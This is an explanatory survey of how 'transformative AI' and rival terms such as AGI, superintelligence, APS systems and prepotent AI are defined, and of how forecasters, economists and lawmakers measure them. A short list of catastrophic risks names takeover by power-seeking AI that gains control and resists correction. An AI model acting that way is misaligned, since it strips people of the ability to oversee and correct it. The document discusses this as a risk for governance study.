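# Transformative AI and its rival concepts: superintelligence, mind-like AI and autonomous agents

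## The labels for very capable AI and what they are for

Researchers, companies and governments use dozens of overlapping names for artificial intelligence (AI) that is far more capable or consequential than ordinary software. The best known are artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and transformative AI. The names come from people with different worries and are based on different properties: how much a system changes the world, how able it is, how closely it resembles a human mind, how it acts, or which dangerous thing it can do. The choice of name matters because forecasters use these terms to say what they are predicting, companies to say what they are building, and legislators to say what a law covers.

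Whether a system belongs with the AI that people worry about can depend on the label used. Suppose a company builds a program that takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof that a computer can check line by line. The program outperforms every living mathematician, but it runs no factory, holds no money, and sits idle between questions because it has no goal of its own.

### The main labels, applied to a theorem prover

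*Transformative AI* is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces the definition to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The definition refers only to effects, so the prover qualifies if its theorems remake physics and engineering, but not if they are merely published in journals. Nobody knows on launch day which will happen. Karnofsky later coined *PASTA* for AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The prover is not PASTA because proving theorems is only one of those activities.

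Labels for a level of ability exclude the prover more clearly. *Superintelligence*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, but the prover does so in only one. *High-level machine intelligence*, a term from surveys of AI researchers, usually means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks.

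AGI is the most loosely defined of these labels. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide a range of tasks it must cover. Since 2023, people have claimed that AGI has already arrived under some of these definitions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term for AI at the level of the median human, and adds that the first such system will already be superhuman at many tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence is unlikely to settle the dispute, because "intelligence" mixes description with praise, as "democracy" and "art" do.

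*Mind-like AI* is AI pictured as having a mind. That can mean consciousness, a human range of abilities, or a single self with beliefs and goals, and a system could have one of these without the others. The prover lacks a human range of abilities and has no goals. Whether it is conscious is an open question, but its proofs would be the same either way.

An *agent* makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. This is distinct from *autonomy*, which is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. The prover is hardly an agent, although a long search for a proof involves a kind of planning. It fits much better into Eric Drexler's picture of *AI services*, in which advanced AI consists of many task-performing systems, only some of which are agents.

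The remaining labels are meant to identify dangerous AI. An *APS system*, in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's term, combines advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. *Prepotent AI* would, once deployed, change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way humans could not stop. The prover is neither, but it may have a *critical capability*, which is a specific ability that could by itself enable extreme harm. It would have one if it could find a flaw in the mathematics behind the world's encryption, even though it has no general intelligence and no goals of its own.

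### Four families of definition

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for very capable AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023). He sorts them into four families and describes the strengths and weaknesses of each.

| What the definition describes | Examples | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form of the system | Strong AI, AGI, superintelligence, AI services | Familiar words that do not depend on one engineering method | Ambiguous, hard to measure, and apt to miss systems that are dangerous without being general |
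| The path of development | Seed AI (a small system that improves itself), whole-brain emulation, models above a computing threshold | Close to actual research programmes | Brittle if research takes another path |
| The effect on society | Transformative AI, general-purpose technology | Allows comparison with past technologies | Often observable only afterwards |
| A critical capability | PASTA, APS systems, prepotent AI | Aims at the abilities that people fear | Nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance |

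The families classify definitions better than terms, because one term can have definitions in more than one family. Most definitions of AGI describe a form of AI. But Maas lists one well-known version, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", under effects on society, although the definition also sets a level of ability and a way of acting. Two people who both use the term AGI can therefore be watching for different events.

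Maas asks what a definition is for rather than which definition is best. People who want to build advanced AI need to agree on which methods count as progress and what the end point is, so definitions by form or path serve them well. People who want to study what AI does to economies, armies or politics care more about its effects than its engineering. Regulators need words that a court or an agency can apply to a particular system. A term can therefore suit one group but not another. "Transformative AI" is useful to a historian, but a regulator who waited for a new industrial revolution would act too late.

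Even a definition that looks neutral influences the people who use it. Maas cites work by Murdick and colleagues, who found that which country appears to lead in AI research depends on how that research is defined. Krafft and colleagues found that AI researchers tend to define AI by technical function, while policymakers more often define it by similarity to human performance, which may draw their attention to future threats.

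### What a legal definition has to do

Regulation makes the heaviest demands on a definition. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew six requirements from European and American law:

- It must not be over-inclusive, covering cases that need no regulation.
- It must not be under-inclusive, leaving out cases that do.
- It must be precise enough to settle whether a given case falls under it.
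- People without expert knowledge should be able to understand it.
- It should be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and with the information they usually have.
- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress.

By this standard, Schuett found that existing definitions of AI fail. John McCarthy, for example, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. His definition covers a game-playing program that needs no law. It also leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals, even though a safety law should cover it.

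Schuett proposes that legislators start with the risk they want to reduce, then name the techniques, applications or capabilities that cause it. Definitions based on capabilities are fairly precise and flexible but still cover too much. For example, a rule for systems that can move objects in the physical world would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots. Legislators can address this by combining techniques, applications and capabilities, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that learn from labelled examples. For AGI, Schuett doubts that anyone can define "generality" precisely enough for law, and suggests naming abilities that might lead to AGI, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly.

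Courts already interpret many vague terms in laws, but Schuett argues that "AI" is vaguer than most and that leaving its definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. Schuett acknowledges that how much this matters depends on the legal system, because common-law lawyers are more used to letting courts build up a definition case by case. In the United States, though, statutory wording now matters more than it did. Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, point to the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which weakened federal agencies' power to interpret and update the terms Congress gives them. They also hold that no single definition of AI is correct and that changing a few words can alter a law's reach.

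### Two proxies and their cost

A legal definition is usually a proxy. The legislator is concerned about some harm and picks something that can be measured or named and seems to go with it. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for laws in which the proxy does not track the harm, and gives two examples.

In the 1990s the US government required licences to export "high-performance computers" to countries such as China and Russia, to keep them from using the machines for weapons work. It defined these computers by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to Maas, the threshold began at 195 MTOPS. By January 1996 the threshold for the more sensitive countries was 2,000 for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. In August 2000 the President set a single limit of 28,000. Five months later the limit rose to 85,000, a change that the Bureau of Export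 Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) calls the sixth revision.

Some of this was due to faster chips, which a government can handle by continuing to update the limit. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of the US Congress, identified a worse fault. The rule applied to each machine separately, but buyers could link many cheap, uncontrolled machines into a cluster. Engineers had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available parts, two and a half times the limit then in force. A research centre in India, one of the sensitive countries, had its own cluster. Clusters were not a perfect substitute, since Los Alamos scientists told GAO that they were harder to run than to build. Still, raising the limit could not fix a rule that measured machines individually. The January 2001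 revision even gave clustering as a reason for raising the limit, so the government was now adjusting the threshold to keep up with the capability it was meant to deny.

The other case concerns a phrase in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which states promise "not to place in orbit around the earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". That year American intelligence saw signs that the Soviet Union was testing a "fractional orbital bombardment system". An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls on its target without entering orbit. The Soviet vehicle entered a low orbit of about 100 miles and fired a braking rocket before completing one lap. Maas reads the words "in orbit" as a loophole that the Soviets used.

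The US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that the system was lawful because the Soviets had agreed not to put warheads in "full orbit", and this was a fractional one (Pentagon transcript, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, objected the next day that the treaty does not mention a full orbit. He wrote that an object is in orbit once it has the height and speed to go all the way round, even if someone brings it down early.

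The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* disputes that there was a loophole. It argues that the negotiators meant the ban to be narrow, stopping states from stationing warheads in space in peacetime but allowing weapons that would carry a warhead there only in war. A statement drafted that week for possible use in the Senate, filed with the Pentagon transcript, takes the same view. The statement is weak evidence of what the negotiators meant, because officials wrote it after the tests to defend a position already taken. They also had a motive, since the narrow reading protected America's own nuclear-armed missile interceptors.

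So the treaty is a less clear failure than the export rule, because judging a proxy requires knowing which harm it stands for. The treaty's wording did stop states from stationing nuclear warheads in space, though it failed within a year if the aim was to keep them out of space altogether.

### The risks, and four tests for a concept

For very capable AI, four risks of catastrophe dominate the discussion:

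- Takeover by power-seeking AI: systems with goals that people did not intend gain control and resist correction.
- Misuse by people: someone uses AI to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon.
- Gradual disempowerment: people lose control through many small handovers to AI, with no single takeover.
- Lock-in of a bad regime: a small group uses AI to seize power and keep it for a very long time.

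Some writers would make the list narrower. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose keeping "existential risk" for human extinction, and describe two main routes to it: accidents and misuse, and AI with misaligned goals. Their definition would exclude a permanent tyranny that left its subjects alive. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term more broadly, to include dystopias from which humanity cannot recover. A concept of dangerous AI that ignored such dystopias would leave out something many people fear.

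Four questions are enough to compare the labels against these risks. They condense Schuett's requirements and one more from Maas, that people should be able to tell before a system's release whether a definition applies to it.

1. Does the concept cover the AI systems and developments that bring the risks?
2. Does it avoid flagging harmless ones?
3. Can observers tell in time whether it applies, while they can still act?
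4. What does it assume about how people will build AI?

A definition can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Some current proposals define a "frontier model" by the computation used to train it, for example more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer can work out that number before training begins, so the definition does very well on timing. It does worse on coverage, because it could miss a specialised tool for designing pathogens, which might need far less computation, and it includes large models that turn out to be harmless. It also depends on dangerous abilities continuing to come from scale, so Maas warns that it may prove an unstable proxy, much as MTOPS did. The theorem prover could fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how much computation its makers used.

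## How transformative AI was defined

The term "transformative AI" comes from a funding decision. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and had to specify which AI it meant. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, began by asking what the largest effect of AI could conceivably be, a question the organisation asks about any cause. For reforms of American policy, the answer had been changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he wanted a larger benchmark, and asked whether its effects could compare with the most significant developments in history. He had in mind the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

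He saw two main ways for AI to match them. It could outperform people in so many jobs that it transformed the economy. Or it could contribute so much to science or engineering, perhaps in a single field, that some other powerful technology arrived far sooner than expected.

### Two definitions

Karnofsky's first definition is the well-known one, AI that "precipitates a transition" at least as large as those two revolutions. He offers this as a rough, conceptual statement. Because it leaves so much to judgment, he added a second definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

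- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned over half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its core that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

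The first description requires AI that could work without human scientists. Karnofsky thought scientists might well keep working alongside such systems to get results faster, but he set this requirement because it clearly distinguishes transformative AI from the AI of 2016. In the third description, AI is itself the transforming technology, as with an army of autonomous weapons. If AI instead invents a very cheap source of energy, the energy source transforms the world and the AI only developed it.

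Neither definition strictly implies the other, although Karnofsky thinks that anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first. He gives no counterexamples, but suppose AI could do most of the world's jobs for the price of human labour and every government banned it. It would meet the second definition but not the first, because no transition would follow.

The theorem prover can also illustrate the opposite case. If its proofs allowed human physicists to design a cheap fusion reactor, and abundant energy then remade civilisation, the prover would arguably have precipitated the transition and so met the first definition. But it would fail all three descriptions, because it could not have run the physicists' experiments, it could do hardly any of the world's jobs, and the technology historians would credit is the reactor, which has no AI at its core.

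In the same post, Karnofsky used the second definition to forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. The descriptions about science and AI-centred technology both require a transition to happen eventually, but the description about jobs depends only on what AI can do and at what cost. The forecast could therefore come true in a year when the economy looked much as it had before.

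### Why the term is broader than AGI or superintelligence

Neither definition mentions a mind. Karnofsky set aside whether AI could have human-like consciousness or emotions because he wanted to classify AI by its potential impact and considered those debates separate. A system that has no feelings or lacks many human abilities can still qualify if it is capable enough to change the world.

Karnofsky also compared the term with superintelligence, AGI and high-level machine intelligence. High-level machine intelligence then meant AI that does most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than the version that covers every task. He expected AI that met any of the three definitions to also meet the description about jobs. The footnotes to his Open Philanthropy post mention one exception, which is that such a system might cost more than human workers. He considered this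 minor because computing tends to get cheaper quickly.

The reverse does not hold, since AI could transform the world by outperforming people in only a few domains. In one of Karnofsky's three examples, AI reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. It might be useless at teaching children or running a hotel, but it would count as transformative if it sped up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. In another, AI accelerates only some especially important areas of science and remains limited elsewhere.

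The third example is a leap in surveillance. States have long been able to collect more information than their officials can read, and AI could do much of the work of interpreting it. Karnofsky is less sure about this example, and says whether it would count as transformative depends on how it played out. It might change civilisation if it let a government detect every opponent and so never lose power, but not if it only helped police solve more burglaries.

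Karnofsky wanted the term to include these cases for two reasons. First, their benefits and risks could deserve a funder's attention even if they differed from those of superintelligence. Second, if AI can transform the world without reproducing all or even most of what human brains do, there are more routes to transformative AI, and at least one may be short. The looser definition also let him use surveys about stricter concepts, since a looser target should arrive no later than a stricter one. In a survey of leading researchers that Müller and Bostrom published in 2014, respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. The survey supported his forecast only weakly, because he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought.

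### How large a change Karnofsky meant

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who came across the definition without knowing the organisation's work misunderstood it. He thought the mistake understandable because people were already saying that AI would bring a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds like the same claim but usually refers to a much smaller change.

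To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The data come from a longer personal project that he did not present as his employer's view. There Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, explains what each measure stands for:

- Life expectancy at birth stands for physical health. The world average probably stayed between 25 and 30 years until industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak.
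- Output per person stands for economic well-being. On the estimates he used, it hovered between 90 and 200 dollars a year until 1800 and reached 6,539 by 2000, all in 1990 international dollars.
- The share of people in extreme poverty covers the bottom of the income scale, where extra money matters most. For nearly all of history that share was nearly everyone.
- Energy captured per person, in food, fuel and raw materials, stands for the power to get things done. The figures cover only the most advanced regions of East and West.
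- War-making capacity stands for technology in general. A society that can deliver bombs to the other side of the world within hours can deliver people and goods there too.
- The share of people living in a democracy stands for political freedom. It was 0.69% in 1800.

All six improve sharply soon after 1800. The Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and what people call the second and third industrial revolutions are small by comparison. Muehlhauser gives the example of a universal cure for cancer, which would add only about 2.8 years to American life expectancy. An AI system that cured every cancer and did nothing else would be a wonderful invention, but by this standard it would fall far short of transformative.

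The chart is better evidence of how large the change was than of what caused it. Muehlhauser assumed that the industrial revolution was the main cause, and said that this was "quite plausibly wrong". He also found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties, either of which might show a different pattern. But the jump is still very large, even with a generous allowance for these gaps.

It also creates a difficulty for one of Karnofsky's examples of potentially transformative AI, an AI that sped up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. By Muehlhauser's measures, the Scientific Revolution was not a transformative change. The example still works if faster science leads to faster growth, as it may have in the eighteenth century, but then the transition is the later growth rather than the faster science.

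A transition can also be for the worse. Recorded history offers no model for this, so Muehlhauser looked at the deadliest events he could find. By his estimates, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, and the First World War and the 1918 influenza together killed about 4.1%. Neither seems to have changed the long-run course of the measures. He therefore guessed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that he would begin to worry seriously about a reverse industrial revolution if about 15% of the world's population died, which was then 1.1 billion people. He added that a worldwide authoritarian regime could have an effect of that size with far fewer deaths. By the 15% threshold, AI that helped someone kill 3% of humanity might not count as transformative.

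### Rival definitions

Other writers adopted the term but changed how large an impact it required. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda for the field, defines transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Dafoe deliberately sets the threshold above the everyday reorganisation of industries but low enough to include changes smaller than the industrial revolution. He calls changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution "revolutionary impacts".

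Dafoe's broader concept lets researchers join the wider conversation about AI, most of which is not about revolutions, but he accepts that it may draw their attention away from the effects that matter most. He thinks this risk is worth taking partly because great changes can have unimpressive beginnings. Most people who saw the first domesticated plants or steam engines would not have thought them revolutionary. His definition also mentions power explicitly. AI that allowed one country to destroy another's nuclear forces in a first strike could radically change the balance of power without changing the world's output.

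A year later Zhang and Dafoe went back to a historical benchmark, describing AI whose "long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution". This is close to Karnofsky's scale, but it omits the agricultural revolution and uses "may" instead of a definite verb.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, makes a more modest comparison, likening AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. He calls AI an "enabler", a general-purpose technology used in many others, unlike a missile or a tank, which has a single purpose. Electricity changed daily life almost everywhere, but it belongs to the second industrial revolution, one of the later waves that Muehlhauser wanted to distinguish from transformative change.

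By 2019, "transformative" was being used for changes of at least two different sizes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, collected the competing definitions and found fault with all of them. Dafoe's is circular because it explains "transformative" by "radical" without saying what counts as radical. Comparison with the industrial revolution avoids this circularity, but what a comparable change would look like, or how AI would cause it, is far from obvious. Gruetzemacher had previously co-written a definition based on the share of economically useful work that AI takes over, but it sets only a lower bound.

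### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone kept the term "transformative AI" and divided it into levels, two in their first version and three in a revision that appeared in 2022. All the levels involve what they call practically irreversible change in the course of human life and progress. Their example of irreversibility is the QWERTY keyboard, patented for typewriters in 1878. Many people now think the layout is inferior, but so much depends on it that it is very unlikely to change. The keyboard was not transformative on the scale of electricity, however, so irreversibility alone cannot measure the size of a change. The revised version adds measures of breadth, which is how many aspects of life the change reaches, and extremity, which is how large the change is relative to the time it takes.

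| Level | What the AI could bring about | Historical comparison | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and their effect on war | Drone swarms, widespread surveillance |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life, probably with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Much better language models, automated decision-making |
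| Radically transformative | The same breadth, but extreme enough to bend the measures of human progress or reverse trends that seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that does most economically relevant tasks, as one system or as many services |

The first two rows differ in how broad the change was. Nuclear weapons permanently and suddenly changed war between great powers but left most of daily life unchanged, whereas electricity affected nearly everything. The last two rows differ in how extreme the change was. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rely on Muehlhauser's work to argue that electricity, despite its broad effects, did not lead to a break in measures of human well-being like the one that followed the industrial revolution.

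The bottom row is not modelled on a single invention. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that historians disagree about how much the steam engine contributed, and that the great revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with social conditions. They think AI could still fit this pattern, because it is less a single technology than a method that produces many, such as language processing, computer vision and robotics. The same history poses a problem for Karnofsky's second definition, because two of its three descriptions depend on identifying the technology that was the most significant driver of a transition, and historians still dispute which technology that was for the Industrial Revolution.

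Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed the new scheme because they thought discussion of AI focused on either its immediate effects or human-level and superintelligent machines, and neglected the large changes in between. Many researchers considered radical transformation centuries away or impossible. A middle level let them discuss large changes without first settling whether or when radical transformation would happen.

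This gave an established term a second meaning. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "radically transformative AI" for what Karnofsky calls transformative AI, and "transformative AI" for something smaller. Both usages have survived. The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, a reference page last edited in 2023, gives Karnofsky's wording. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, use the newer scheme in a role-playing exercise about competition between states and companies. They suggest that the generative AI of 2024 was beginning to have effects at the middle level. They reserve "radically transformative" for the most advanced technology in the game, which players can reach either as a goal-driven AGI or as a comprehensive set of AI services. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether transformative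 AI is arriving.

### "Precipitates" and "potential"

The definitions differ in their verbs as well as in scale, and the verb matters at least as much to anyone who has to judge a system before its release. Karnofsky's definition uses "precipitates", which describes something that happens, so calling a system transformative on the day of its release can only be a prediction.

In his note for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser suggested that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had not yet happened. In his chart, estimated world output per person was still only 300 dollars in 1850, and it later rose to more than twenty times that. An observer who waited for such measures to rise would probably have recognised the transition decades after the best time to influence it.

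In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone defined the levels by the change that AI capabilities or products "lead to". Their revised levels refer to AI with the "potential" to lead to such change, because nobody can be certain in advance how a type of system will affect society. With the new wording, people can ask whether a system meets the definition while they can still act on the answer.

The definition also fits how technologies come to matter. Horowitz argues that an invention's effect often depends as much on how people adopt it as on the invention itself. His example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but, because they were the best in the world at using battleships, saw it as a way to supply battleships with spotter planes. The Japanese and American navies used it as a floating airfield and transformed naval warfare. The carrier had the potential to do this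 from the start, whether or not a particular navy used it that way.

But the people best placed to judge the carrier's potential in 1918 got it wrong, and they were not unusual. Dafoe notes that about ten years passed after the discovery of penicillin before a major funder recognised that it was worth serious investment. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. Reviewers judging an AI system's potential before release could likewise approve one whose importance nobody had noticed.

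The definition could just as easily cover too much, because almost any widely used technology could change something permanently under some circumstances. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that AI that already existed when they wrote might be narrowly transformative if people used more of it. Their levels set no minimum probability or time limit, and they expect claims about which AI could reach which level to be highly subjective. A regulator who adopted the definition would have to decide how likely the change must be, how soon it must happen, and what to assume about who uses the system. They observe that the outcome of surveillance depends more on politics than on the technology. Inspecting surveillance software would therefore do little to show whether it meets the definition.

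The lower levels are also not reliable early warnings of the highest one. The domestication of plants and the steam engine came before the great revolutions, but nuclear weapons led to no broader transformation, at least directly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a sudden advance could have radical effects without smaller ones beforehand.

Of these formulations, Karnofsky's job-based description comes closest to a test that could be run before release. An evaluator can give a system the tasks that people do for a living, check whether it needs help, and compare its cost with wages. The range of tasks makes this laborious, but the evaluator doesn't have to predict how the system will change history. However, the description applies late, since a system that monitors a whole population, or a theorem prover whose results transform physics, might have its effect years before any AI could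 perform half of the world's paid labour.

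## Measuring transformation by growth, labour and science

A comparison with the Industrial Revolution is too vague for forecasters to check, so since 2016 forecasters and economists have tried to quantify "transformative" by measuring economic growth, the work that machines can do, or the research they can automate. Forecasts can differ by decades depending on which measure is used.

### A tenfold acceleration of growth

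In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She defined it as software that affects the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, and measured this effect by economic growth. Gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows by 2 to 3% a year, so by analogy transformative AI would have to raise growth to 20 to 30% a year.

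An economy that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is nearly 700 years at 0.1% growth, about 70 at 1%, about 23 at 3% and about 2.6 at 30%. In the 23 years that an economy growing at 3% takes to double, one growing at 30% expands more than 400-fold. The "extreme change" case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32% higher by 2030, a gain that an economy at the top of Cotra's range would make in little more than a year.

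The threshold is so high because Cotra multiplied today's growth rate by the same factor as the Industrial Revolution did. The Industrial Revolution added only about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and adding the same amount today would give a rate of 3 to 4%. But multiplying captures an acceleration better. Going from 3% to 4% shortens the doubling time only from 23 years to 18, while the Industrial Revolution shortened it from 700 years to 70.

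Cotra's test also assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Suppose a system could run laboratories, offices and factories at a profit, but most governments banned it and world growth stayed at 3%. The system would still pass if growth would have reached 20 to 30% without the bans. This assumption keeps politics and slow management out of the definition, so that it describes what the software could do for an economy. But unless growth actually reaches 20%, national accounts cannot show whether a system passes, and someone has to model how fast the economy would grow if the software were used that widely.

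The growth threshold may have had little influence on Cotra's own forecast. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, she used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation training a transformative model would take. Her estimates ran from about 10^28 arithmetic operations, based on a brain's activity from birth to age 32, to about 10^41, based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, which gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The summary's author suspects that Cotra would have used the same comparisons with a somewhat different definition. If so, the forecast is mainly about when brain-scale training becomes affordable, and it is a separate assumption that such a model could speed up growth tenfold.

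### What economists count

The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set a lower threshold on a different quantity, the growth of total factor productivity. They define transformative AI as AI that increases this growth by at least three to five times the historical averages (reported in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Their paper, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, sets out nine areas for study, from economic growth to human well-being.

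The research organisation RAND divides growth in output per hour worked into better-quality labour, more capital for each worker, and a remainder called total factor productivity. The remainder roughly measures how much more an economy gets from the same workers and machines. If total factor productivity had been growing at 1% a year, the threshold would lie between 3% and 5%. With nothing else changing, growth at those rates doubles output in 14 to 23 years, several times slower than Cotra's test requires.

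An AI system could pass Cotra's test but fail the economists' test. If an economy grew mainly by building ever more robots and computer chips, statisticians would credit much of the growth to capital, and total factor productivity might rise only modestly. The economists' threshold of "at least three to five times" the historical average is also ambiguous, since it leaves unclear whether AI that quadruples productivity growth would qualify. The result also depends on which country and period are used to calculate the average.

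The same three economists, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, had earlier been wary of any single threshold. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, their 2024 draft, listed dozens of possible indicators, and they expected that none would necessarily show a sharp boundary. Annual output growth of 30% was one of the thresholds they collected from other people. Some of their indicators could move before growth does. Share prices and interest rates, for example, partly reflect investors' expectations, so they might provide a warning that productivity figures cannot.

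In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe asking contributors to a September 2025 conference to assume that a certain technology exists and work out what follows. They set no growth threshold. One description they offered of the technology was the "country of geniuses in a data center" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It consists of millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest people in virtually every cognitive domain and work 10 to 100 times faster.

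Defining the technology by its abilities suits the purpose better than a growth threshold would, because it leaves open whether transformative AI will speed up growth, which some of the contributors doubted. If fast growth were part of the definition, the answer would trivially be yes. In the same collection, Coyle and Poquiz also give a reason to distrust growth as a measure. GDP leaves out free digital goods and many improvements in quality, so AI might change the economy much more than the official figures show.

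### Counting tasks and jobs

The simplest way to measure AI's effect on labour is to choose a share of human work and see when machines can do it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) define transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in 50% or more of economically useful work. They acknowledge that researchers had not agreed on a threshold, so they asked about several in a 2018 survey, which 164 people at three AI conferences completed. The questionnaire did not mention transformative AI. Its questions were about when AI systems, taken together, could perform a given percentage of the tasks people were then paid to do, at least as well as a typical human.

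The median respondent saw an even chance of AI reaching 50% of tasks in 10 years (2028), 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years (2068). Fifteen people gave answers that amounted to "never" for 99% of tasks, compared with five for 50%.

The definition these questions were meant to serve requires AI to replace people, but the questions cover only whether AI could do the tasks, with no limit on cost. They also give every task equal weight, whether a hundred people do it or it fills the working day of millions. AI that could do half the tasks on the list might therefore be able to do much more, or much less, than half the work.

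A threshold based on a share of tasks must also specify the date of the task list. The investor Vinod Khosla has suggested a threshold of 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that human tasks change in response to automation, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800. Most people still work because they moved on to other tasks. Gruetzemacher's survey avoids this difficulty by fixing the list in 2018, but an economy could automate most of a fixed list while its workers worked in jobs that are not on it.

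### Every task or every occupation

The largest effect of wording appears in a series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and compares them with earlier rounds. Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for the full automation of labour, which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded jobs such as jury service, for which being human is an advantage, and both were about feasibility rather than adoption.

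An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in all three rounds the researchers put full automation more than sixty years later:

| Survey round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

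Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI. Respondents may have seen tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they logically are. Also, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about full automation, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about that occupation could well have led them to give later dates.

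A smaller change in the questions also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and others gave its probability by a given year. Both groups used the same definition of HLMI, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

Readers can also mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap but describes HLMI as AI that carries out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That easier definition comes from the older survey by Müller and Bostrom. The gap is puzzling only because both questions in the 2023 survey cover all human work. If the survey had defined HLMI by "most professions", a long gap would be unsurprising, because that is a much lower bar than "all occupations".

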